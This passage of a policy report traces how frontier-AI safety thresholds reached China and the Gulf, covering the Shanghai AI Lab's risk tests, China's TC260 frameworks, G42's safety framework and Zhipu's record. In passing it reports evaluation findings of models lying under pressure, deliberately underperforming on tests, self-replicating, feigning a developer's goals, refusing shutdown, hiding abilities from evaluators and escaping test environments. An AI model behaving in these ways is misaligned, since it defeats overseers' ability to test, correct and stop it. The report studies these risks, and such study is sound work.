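*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper that guides the laboratory's approach, argues for keeping safety and capability in balance. It introduces the yellow line to "complement and extend" existing safeguards such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which predates the Seoul commitments by eight months. The paper thus cites a foreign source for a Chinese threshold, but that source is a company's policy rather than the summit.

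The red lines are probably also related to the five that Chinese and Western scientists proposed at the Beijing dialogue in March 2024. The Shanghai laboratory's test areas cover all of those except power-seeking, while the Seoul text has no list of dangers. Concordia AI is a plausible link between the Beijing red lines and the Shanghai framework, since its founder, Brian Tse, promoted the red lines at the Seoul summit and his organisation then helped write the framework.

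The Shanghai framework is strong evidence that the idea of thresholds spread to China, and fairly weak evidence that the Seoul commitments caused this. The commitments may have made the idea more respectable, but a Chinese researcher who had read Anthropic's policy and followed the Beijing dialogue already had most of what was needed to write the framework.

### What the laboratory tested

The laboratory published test results along with the framework. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025: nine American, eight Chinese and one French. They ranged from open models with 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek's, with 685 billion, and included closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers measured general ability on 12 benchmarks, to compare it with risk, and then tested for seven dangers.

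| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Finding a hidden piece of text on a server; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Correcting faulty laboratory protocols; knowledge of hazards and willingness to refuse | Most models possibly in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
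| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow a developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without help | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

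No model crossed a red line. For biology and chemistry, however, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said it would need more detailed threat modelling to say more. It also found that newer models were gradually getting lower safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

The laboratory also borrowed software, using Inspect, an open-source testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, for some of its measurements of general ability. Elmgren and colleagues cite this as a sign of convergence, along with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's observation that the laboratory was studying similar risks to British and American evaluators, using similar methods. Unlike shared wording in a pledge, a shared tool makes results easier to compare.

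In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published a new edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested 13 models, eight of them Chinese, and updated five of the seven risk areas, leaving out biology and chemistry as well as collusion. The models now included Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and MiniMax's M2.1, so a Chinese institute was testing models from two Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments.

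The researchers added 17 complex cyberattack scenarios to their benchmark, bringing it to 32 environments. Models quickly solved the easier hacking puzzles but failed those that required long-range planning or complicated reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes.

More worryingly, the deception experiments showed that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects if only 1–5% of the training examples in an experiment were flawed. The researchers also studied agents that pick up bad habits as they store memories and build their own tools, and found that safety reminders in the instructions gave only superficial protection. They had more success with persuasion, where a new training method reduced the shift in a model's opinions by up to 62.36% without making it less capable.

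The summary table in the 2026 edition, unlike the previous edition's, has no column for risk zones. A zone rating for Zhipu's or MiniMax's model would have been a useful outside check on a Seoul signatory.

The larger gap between this work and the Seoul promise is that a Seoul signatory tests its own model and promises to hold it back at a threshold. That norm requires developers to accept the threshold for themselves. The Shanghai laboratory tested other organisations' models, which makes it more independent, but it had no power to stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from releasing anything. The laboratory also develops its own models, the Intern series, but neither edition tested one.

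In November 2026 one Chinese developer moved closer to that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by Concordia AI and Zhipu staff, adopts the Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines for models that anyone can download. It advises developers to suspend release when a model crosses a red line. It also argues that a given level of ability should count as more dangerous in an open-weight model, since the developer can't supervise the copies.

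These are recommendations, and Zhipu does not promise in the document to follow them. Still, Zhipu, a Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments, has now put its name to a detailed rule for withholding a model, and it took the lines from a Shanghai laboratory. This largely fits Acharya's theory that a foreign idea becomes easier to adopt once a respected local institution has reworked it.

### The national standards committee

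The Shanghai framework is easy to confuse with a government document of a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, released that document on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) describes it as the work of the government together with research organisations and leading companies. The government framework carries more official weight than anything the laboratory publishes, because TC260 answers to the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that decides which chatbots may go on sale.

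Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the committee's document. Two are familiar from Western safety frameworks: AI helping terrorists obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and humans losing control of advanced systems. The committee recommends keeping sensitive material out of training data to address the first risk, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations to address the second.

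The committee proposes to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, whereas the Seoul commitments ask each company to write its own thresholds. Sector regulators would then adapt the grades to their fields. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards faster than the United States does. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

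Sheehan and Singer also conclude that the document is mainly for a domestic audience. The committee released the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China presented a different initiative. However, the first version had an explicit diplomatic purpose, and both versions came with an official English translation. A mainly domestic audience makes the concern about catastrophe more credible, since a document written for Chinese regulators has little reason to include concerns meant to impress foreigners. It also weakens the case that a foreign pledge prompted that concern.

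On this evidence, Chinese officials and Western developers now worry about many of the same dangers, but they agree much less on how to handle them. The officials expect to use standards and regulators.

The next version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), was released in September 2026 and went further in both directions. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of test environments and into real systems. These reports also show how quickly the Shanghai laboratory's February findings on cyberattacks became outdated. The framework calls for research towards shared rules on catastrophic risk. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

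But the committee also lists export controls among the safety risks of AI. It complains that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. No Western developer's safety framework lists American trade policy as a risk.

### A voice abroad without a budget

The best-documented case of diffusion is the AI safety institute. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Chinese scientists and officials attended, and some of them set out to create a counterpart, according to Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews.

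At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of AI safety institutes. Rumours and rival bids followed, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up their own institutes. In September, the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a Chinese network resembling a safety institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit.

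The idea of an AI safety institute can be traced from a foreign announcement to a Chinese organisation, CnAISDA, through people who were present for both. Nobody has traced the industry pledge this way. The British institute tests models and deals with its counterparts abroad, but CnAISDA took on only the diplomacy and left testing to its members, such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its Chinese name means "network", and building it from existing bodies spared the government from choosing between them.

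In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA, but its exact relationship with the state was unclear. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks, but CnAISDA had no means of putting them into practice. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing supported it mainly to take part in global discussions.

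CnAISDA is therefore useful chiefly as a point of contact, though foreign scientists can also meet its leaders elsewhere. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that includes the CnAISDA leaders Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, as well as Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. They served with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Frontier Model Forum's Chris Meserole. Yicai's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reports that a forum in Shanghai in July 2026 brought together more than 20 experts and policymakers, including people from United Nations bodies and foreign AI companies, and released five pieces of safety research.

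Several pieces of evidence for diffusion come from one small and unusually international circle, so they are less independent than they look. Xue, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety before Seoul, and Tse's organisation helped write both the Shanghai framework and the one with Zhipu. These people fit Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of norm entrepreneurs, but their involvement is limited evidence of what the typical Chinese AI company thinks.

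### The case for parallel tracks

A sceptic can read most of this history differently. China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative before it went to Bletchley, and did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. It has since promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that the organisation would be an important milestone in the history of AI, according to a headline published alongside *AI 안전 거버넌스 성과 상하이서 집중 발표* (2026) on the Korean-language site of CRI, China's state radio. TC260 names the organisation as a platform for agreeing on rules.

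Chinese officials also trace their safety work to Chinese sources. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which announces the new TC260 framework, presents the earlier versions as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative and mentions neither Bletchley nor Seoul. Meanwhile, the United States has restricted trade with Chinese institutions that take part in safety research. In March 2025 it put the Beijing Academy of AI, a member of CnAISDA, on the Entity List. The listing does not forbid conversations with the academy, but Elmgren and colleagues expect it to discourage them.

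On this view, two rival powers noticed the same dangerous technology at about the same time and each wrote its own rules. The texts look alike because they address the same problem, and any competent engineer would suggest testing a model before releasing it.

That explanation accounts very well for the forums and for why Alibaba and Tencent signed a Chinese document rather than a British and Korean one. It accounts less well for the details, because rivals working separately would be unlikely to cite Anthropic's scaling policy, run British test software or refer companies to OpenAI's framework. The complaint about export controls is about access to technology, and an official can resent American chip policy and still think that an American test for dangerous knowledge is good.

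Support for thresholds has even come from a Chinese-led forum, which one would not expect if rival forums meant rival norms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and set thresholds in advance. It also recommends that they keep the ability to take over from a system or shut it down. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors included people from CAICT, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, though the paper does not represent the official position of any of them.

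The countries involved do not divide neatly into two blocs. At the Paris summit, China signed the governments' joint statement, while the United States and Britain, which had done most to put frontier safety on the agenda, refused. The UAE does not fit the picture of two separate tracks at all. Chinese officials resented American export controls, but the same controls pushed the UAE's G42 towards American partners, and so towards the promises those partners had made.

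I think both accounts are partly right, but about different things. Testing methods and ideas about thresholds have moved fairly freely between researchers, while governments have built separate forums and companies have mostly signed commitments proposed by their own side.

If the norm had cascaded, each later summit should have brought in more signatories. The Paris summit added MiniMax and 01.AI to the Seoul list but no Gulf organisation, and the New Delhi summit of February 2026 added no company from China or the Gulf. Neither summit appears to have produced a new company pledge on severe risks that they could have signed instead. The resulting total of three Chinese and two Emirati signatories is too small to call a cascade. The idea of stopping at a threshold kept spreading in China after Paris, but through laboratories and expert reports, where supporting it does not require anyone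 to give up a product launch.

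## Which signatories published the promised framework, and what G42's says

The Seoul signatories made an easily checked promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025. G42 was the only one of the twelve from China or the Gulf, and its framework, as written, compares well with those of much larger American developers. It is much harder to tell whether G42 has ever used the framework to make a decision about a model.

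### Three levels of follow-through

A signatory can follow through at three levels. The first is publishing a framework for managing severe risks. The second is including in it what signatories agreed to, above all thresholds and a promise to stop if the company can't stay within them. The third is applying the framework by testing real models against the thresholds and acting on the results.

Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a company has published a framework. Judging what the framework says takes careful reading, preferably against fixed criteria. It is hardest to judge whether the company applies it, because outsiders have to rely on test results released with a model, an auditor's findings, or news that the company delayed or cancelled a release.

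Cohere, the Canadian signatory, published a framework. It explained that it left out some dangers, such as models that copy themselves, because it considers the research on them immature, which is a defensible view. But when METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025, it found no capability thresholds in Cohere's and no conditions for halting development or deployment. These are the core of paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul commitments.

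The American developer xAI failed at the third level. According to Stelling and colleagues, it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. They also report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds. Its conduct suggests that the earlier example of Tarn, the invented developer that raised its biological threshold in the same week its model crossed it, was plausible.

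### The publication record

The table shows whether each of the twenty signatories had published a framework as of December 2025, according to METR's public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Home country | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published no framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
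| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | None | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None | None |
| France | None | None | Mistral AI |
| China | None | None | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |

Nine of the eleven American signatories had published the promised framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. The companies that missed the deadline included all three Chinese signatories, but also Mistral AI, France's only signatory, and Inflection AI, an American company.

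IBM summarised the AI governance practices it already had, and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance instead of a remote server. The Seoul promise was about severe risks, and METR did not count either document among the twelve, though a narrow document may suit a company that builds only small models.

The signatories look better when their frameworks are counted than when they are graded. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, announced that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not fulfilled the promise in full. It gave six of them an F, and the best mark was Anthropic's B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten that fell short, though both appear on METR's list of publishers. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications,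 cites the group's tracker.

Companies that had outside help were more likely to publish a framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, consistently scored higher than other companies on an earlier set of American pledges. The forum publishes technical guidance partly to help its members comply with voluntary commitments. The six members named in that study (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all published Seoul frameworks. This may only reflect their size, since large companies can afford safety staff and also attract more scrutiny. G42 isn't one of the six, but it also had outside help.

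Stelling and colleagues revised their paper after Anthropic updated its policy in February 2026, and still listed the same six companies as having no framework, although Zhipu claims to have published one.

The bigger change in 2026 was to existing frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The institute still considers the frameworks to have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. Anthropic has revised its policy most visibly. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4, the ninth since September 2023.

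Those legal deadlines make recent American frameworks weaker evidence that companies are keeping the Seoul pledge. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. A company that updates its framework in 2026 may be doing so to keep the Seoul pledge, to comply with the law, or both.

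### What G42 said it would watch for

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. It wrote the document with help from METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

G42's framework sets two Frontier Capability Thresholds, one for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks. G42 uses the term for the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. METR quotes the wording of both thresholds.

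A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, for instance by giving detailed advice or automating some of the work. It also crosses the threshold if it could help someone design new weapons substantially more damaging than existing ones. G42 adds that it needs to develop safeguards for biological design tools, specialised models for designing biological material, and acknowledges that less research exists on these.

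The first part of this threshold is fairly high. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR compared, required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree. Someone with only introductory biology needs more help than a graduate, so a model would have to be more capable to meet this part of G42's threshold than to meet Anthropic's. Microsoft put serious help for a low-skilled person in its highest risk category, "critical".

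The cyber threshold covers models that could automate powerful attacks, on protected or unprotected systems, and do critical damage. It is stricter than those of some of G42's peers in at least one respect. OpenAI's threshold for automated attacks requires a "reasonably hardened" target, whereas an attack on a badly protected one could be enough to meet G42's. How strict G42's threshold is in practice depends largely on what the company considers powerful or critical, which the wording doesn't quantify.

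A numerical threshold would be easier for outsiders to check. xAI, for example, said it would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. But a numerical threshold isn't necessarily safer, because a model that refuses 96% of such questions could still answer the few that matter most.

G42 has described the scope of its thresholds inconsistently. G42's announcement (2025) said the thresholds also covered "autonomous decision-making risks", and the company repeated this in October. But the framework summary on G42's website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions, and METR found only the biological and cyber thresholds. The summary is probably more reliable, because it separates the dangers G42 already monitors from those it might add.

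On that reading, G42's framework has no threshold for losing control of a model. Most of the other published frameworks cover some version of this danger, such as a model that can automate AI research or copy itself to other computers. G42's also leaves out chemical weapons, which Meta, OpenAI and others include.

### From a threshold to its safeguards

G42 sorts its safeguards into two sets of four levels. Deployment Mitigation Levels limit what people can do with a model, and Security Mitigation Levels protect its weights and data from theft. The table combines G42's summary with the security wording that METR quotes.

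| Level | Limits on use | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No special measures; open-source release possible |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filters on prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red-teaming and simulated attacks; theft by a malicious person or group should be highly unlikely |
| 3 | Red-teaming, release in phases, adversarial testing | Encryption, access that depends on more than one person, checks on every request; should resist attempts supported by a state |
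| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | Maximum security; should resist attempts supported by a state |

Suppose G42 trains a new model and intends to release its weights. In tests, the model helps first-year biology students through most of the steps needed to produce a known pathogen, which puts it close to the biological threshold.

Level 1 security is for models with minimal hazardous capabilities, so it no longer applies. It is also the only level at which G42 mentions open-source release. Level 2, for models whose capabilities require controlled access, fits this model better. At that level, G42 would keep the weights on protected servers, filter what users ask, and monitor their conversations for signs that someone was assembling a weapon.

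If a later version could help experts design a pathogen worse than any known one, G42 would probably move up a level, because Level 3 security is for models approaching capabilities that could assist a state's weapons programme. It would encrypt the weights, prevent any employee from accessing them alone, and release the model to a few users before offering it more widely.

If those safeguards weren't enough, G42 would have to hold the model back. Its announcement promised only to add safeguards, change the system's behaviour or "limit deployment". METR, however, lists G42 among the companies whose frameworks contain conditions for halting both deployment and development. When Stelling and colleagues rated how firm such promises were, only four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) reached 50% for a clear policy of halting development, and G42 was among the eight that scored 25% or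 less.

The two highest security levels are also hard to tell apart. At level 3, security should resist concerted, state-supported attempts to steal the weights "or key algorithmic secrets". Level 4 has the same requirement but lists only the weights, so read literally it is slightly less demanding. G42 presumably meant level 4 to be stricter but hadn't yet decided how.

G42's framework does improve on the Seoul commitments in one way. Unlike them, it links open release to a level of danger, which at least gives G42's staff a rule to apply.

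### Who decides at G42

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. According to G42's announcement, the board's members were Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer; Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk; Martin Edelman, the general counsel; and Adele O'Herlihy, the head of responsible AI. Naming them partly fulfils paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, in which companies commit to assigning people and responsibilities.

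All four worked for G42. Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 business behind the company's safety evaluation software, and so had both commercial and safety duties. This is common in AI companies, but it makes outside review more important.

G42 promised to carry out internal audits, bring in external reviewers every year and publish transparency reports. The annual external review goes beyond the Seoul commitments, under which signatories only had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all".

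G42 planned to introduce these measures in three phases. It would set up governance and basic security in the first six months, expand red-teaming and monitoring over the next six, and continue making improvements after that. If the first phase began when the framework was published, the operational safeguards would not all have been in place until about February 2026.

### How graders compared it with the others

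Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, have produced the most detailed grading of the twelve frameworks. They based their 65 criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving 0% if its framework had nothing on the subject. One researcher made the first assessment for the first three groups and another for governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

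The grades covered only what the companies had written, so a developer with excellent practices would score badly if its document was thin, while a detailed document would score well even if the developer ignored it. Firm commitments generally scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

The table shows their results next to a tally from METR's comparison, which records whether each framework contains each of nine common elements, such as thresholds, conditions for halting and a schedule for evaluations.

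| Developer | Elements present, out of nine (METR) | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 5% | 16% |
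| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 12% | 7% |

G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which is a G42 shareholder. This was mostly due to its governance score, which was second only to Anthropic's. It scored 17% on identifying risks and 18% on analysing them, both close to the median.

No company scored well in absolute terms. The median was 18%, and a company that copied the best provision on every criterion would have scored only 54%. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also think much higher scores are possible now, since other companies have already adopted the necessary provisions.

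G42's best result was 90% for describing how secure a model should be at each level of capability, the highest score on that criterion. It also explained better than most why it had left out certain risks. It got 50% for defining its safeguards against misuse, because it set them out in detail for the first three levels but not the fourth. It was one of only two companies to describe any outside check on whether those safeguards work, though the check is optional.

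G42's third place should be discounted somewhat because SaferAI helped write the framework and then graded it, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The grading criteria come from an earlier risk management proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos of SaferAI is also one of the graders. If SaferAI advised G42 based on the same principles, the framework would naturally do well. METR, whose comparison found all nine elements in the framework, had also advised G42. A high grade from an organisation that had no part in the drafting would be more convincing, but these ties don't make either assessment wrong, and Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for every score so that readers can check it.

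The other companies' frameworks also have loopholes. For its most dangerous models, Meta promised protection against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Anthropic and OpenAI, the two top scorers, included clauses allowing them to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without protection, its own would add little risk. The argument makes sense for any one company, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

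G42 compares well with Korea's Naver, which scored 10%. Naver said it would evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. But METR found that Naver's framework had no provisions for securing model weights and no capability thresholds, so an engineer would not know what test result should cause alarm.

### Signs that G42 uses its framework

G42 published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* in October 2025, eight months after the framework, fulfilling another promise. The company said it would update the report annually.

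The report mainly describes how G42 organises its work on responsible AI. A review committee examines AI systems before launch and can halt a project in extreme cases. Frontier models and sensitive uses go to a separate committee, which must also sign off. If a committee considers a proposal too risky, the developers must reduce the risk or the project doesn't go ahead. This is roughly the sequence in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, applied before development begins as well as before release.

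Much of the structure was still new in October 2025. G42 had drawn up the terms of reference for its executive council, the highest oversight body, and described the council as "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had done little so far. The repository that records every model under development was "newly established". Staff were still adding risk information to the company's model cards and introducing procedures for reporting incidents.

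G42 had also not yet had its annual external audit. In October it wrote that "we will conduct" such audits, much as it had in February. The audit wasn't late, because the first year had four months left. A published finding from an outside auditor would be among the best evidence that G42 applies its framework, particularly if the auditor had found something wrong.

G42 gives more detail about its staff training and tests, but most of this has little to do with catastrophic risk. It reports that 92% of full-time employees had completed a basic course on AI risks, ethical requirements and the EU's AI law. It requires automated and manual red-teaming. Its examples of evaluation work are a public ranking of medical language models and AraGen, a public ranking of models that write Arabic. AraGen scores answers on qualities such as correctness, conciseness and harmlessness. Both rankings are useful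 tests for a company that sells AI to hospitals and governments, but a good score on either wouldn't show that a model is below the biological threshold.

G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard together with the framework. It describes the leaderboard as an open platform for measuring models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, built on Inception's evaluation software. The leaderboard shows that G42 did technical work on severe risks as well as writing a policy. But to apply the framework, G42 would have to use a result for one of its own models to assign that model a level, then add the safeguards for that level.

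The transparency report describes the procedure but gives no biological or cyber test results for any G42 model, nor the level that any model received. G42's summary of the Seoul commitments covers red-teaming, risk assessment and public reporting but, like CAICT's, omits thresholds and the promise to withhold a model.

A business leader at G42 who expects to depart from the company's responsible AI policy can request an exception in advance, and G42 may grant one for a limited period. Most large companies have a similar procedure. The Seoul commitments contain no such exception, and it is unclear whether anyone could use G42's to release a model that had crossed a frontier threshold.

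The shortage of results may have an innocent explanation. If G42's own models are well behind the frontier, they probably belong at level 1, which requires only basic safeguards and no special security. G42 could then be applying the framework perfectly and have almost nothing to report. It could easily say so by publishing the test scores that put each model at level 1.

G42's website still offered the framework for download in May 2026. METR's December 2025 list gives update dates only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so G42 had apparently not revised the document in the framework's first ten months. A revision could have filled in level 4 and added a threshold for autonomous models.

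### The institute, MiniMax and 01.AI

The Technology Innovation Institute had the same nine months as G42 to write a framework, and the backing of the same government. The weakness of its Falcon models could reasonably justify a short framework, but not the absence of one, because the signatories had promised to publish a framework regardless of how capable their models were.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers in this position, whose models are "not yet at the forefront". The first part, for use while models are still behind the frontier, contains a threshold for general capability and early thresholds for particular hazards. The second contains more extensive measures for frontier models: thresholds for hazardous capabilities, an early-warning procedure, full evaluations and rules for halting.

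The institute could apply this simply by testing each new Falcon on general benchmarks and releasing the weights as long as the scores stayed below the first threshold. If a model scored above it, the institute would test for biological and cyber dangers before anyone put the model online. The institute could keep its open-source policy for nearly everything it makes, and outsiders would know in advance when the policy stops applying.

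MiniMax has less of an excuse. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested its M2.1 model for severe risks in its February 2026 edition, so at least one serious evaluator thought the company's work belonged in such a study. MiniMax missed the deadline because it signed only three days before the Paris summit, but it still had no framework a year later. METR has also written a fuller sample for developers nearer the frontier, *Example Safety and Security Framework*, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and includes outside assessment before and after release.

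MiniMax and 01.AI signed the AIIA commitments in China, but those are a poor substitute because they include neither a threshold nor a promise to stop. CAICT's pooled disclosures also don't show what either company does.

The case against 01.AI depends on whether it still trains models near the frontier. The Seoul commitments cover only such models, and a company that builds products on other developers' models has no dangerous new capabilities of its own to measure. If 01.AI is in that position, it could settle the matter with a one-page statement that it no longer trains frontier models and promises to publish thresholds before it resumes.

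## What Zhipu AI did after signing

In 2025 Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had published a safety framework. A year later it told the institute that it had not published one. By then Zhipu was a listed company. It still had no framework in June 2026, when it released what was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world.

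In August 2026 Zhipu came closer to doing what it had promised in Seoul. It announced that it would hold back the weights of a new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of security work because the model was so good at hacking. The delay suggests that safety concerns can change how Zhipu releases a model. But Zhipu had never published a threshold, so outsiders could not tell what standard GLM-5.3 had to meet or what would happen if it failed.

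### Two answers about one framework

The institute surveys companies to fill gaps in the public record. Zhipu replied in 2025, as did OpenAI and xAI. It also replied in 2026, when Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The table compares Zhipu's answers.

| Subject | Zhipu in 2025 | Zhipu in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | None published yet |
| Did it release the same version it tested? | Yes | Yes |
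| Training a model for dangerous tasks, as a test | Three or more areas | Probably one area |
| Written policy on telling a regulator about an unacceptable risk | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for keeping AGI under control | Exists, but private | Exists, but private |
| Emergency measures, out of five | Four | Five |
| Technical safety team | Confidential | A "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff |

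The 2026 answer about test training is probably Zhipu's, but the institute's table has blank cells, so another company may have given it. The answers about the framework are clear in both years.

Zhipu's 2026 answer that it had not published a framework matches METR's December 2025 list of frameworks, which includes none from the company. There is no sign that Zhipu published one and then withdrew it, so its 2025 answer that it had published one was almost certainly wrong.

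The survey form may explain the mistake. It had no option between having no published framework and having published one but still putting it into practice. Neither was accurate for a company applying an internal document, and Zhipu may have chosen the second because it better reflected the work it was doing.

Another of its answers makes an internal document more likely. In both years, Zhipu said that a written policy required it to tell a regulator if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The survey defined this as a level of risk that rules out deployment under the company's own framework. If Zhipu read the question carefully, it must have had such a threshold somewhere. But it may have been thinking only of China's rules on generative AI, which already require it to report illegal content and misuse.

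Zhipu could also have been counting the AIIA commitments, which it had signed in December 2024. The survey addressed the question to companies with "equivalent" frameworks as well as to Seoul signatories. The AIIA text fits that description only loosely, since it contains no threshold.

None of these explanations would mean that Zhipu kept its promise, which was to publish a framework.

### Tests that only Zhipu has seen

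In 2025, Zhipu said that before releasing its flagship model, it had trained the model to be good at dangerous tasks to see how dangerous it could become. The tasks involved biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics. OpenAI and xAI both said they had done no tests of this kind on their own flagship models.

This test is particularly important for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further. A well-trained model refuses harmful requests in an ordinary test, but its developer also needs to know what the model could do after other people retrain it. Testers find out by training a private copy further themselves and measuring what it can do.

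OpenAI told the institute that it did not consider the test necessary for models whose weights it does not release. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI added in 2026 that it had run the test in biology and cybersecurity for gpt-oss, whose weights it did release, and had published the findings.

If Zhipu's 2025 answer was accurate, it was running the right test for the kind of model it releases and doing much of what it had agreed to in paragraph I of the Seoul commitments. But it does not appear to have published any results. By 2026 it had apparently narrowed its tests to one area, autonomy and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals. It no longer listed cyberattacks, the subject that would cause Zhipu the most trouble that summer.

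Zhipu also said in 2026 that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its most capable model for dangerous abilities before release. The other four companies that replied (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) said they had. Paragraph VIII doesn't require outside testing, but without such testing nobody could confirm what Zhipu said about its own tests.

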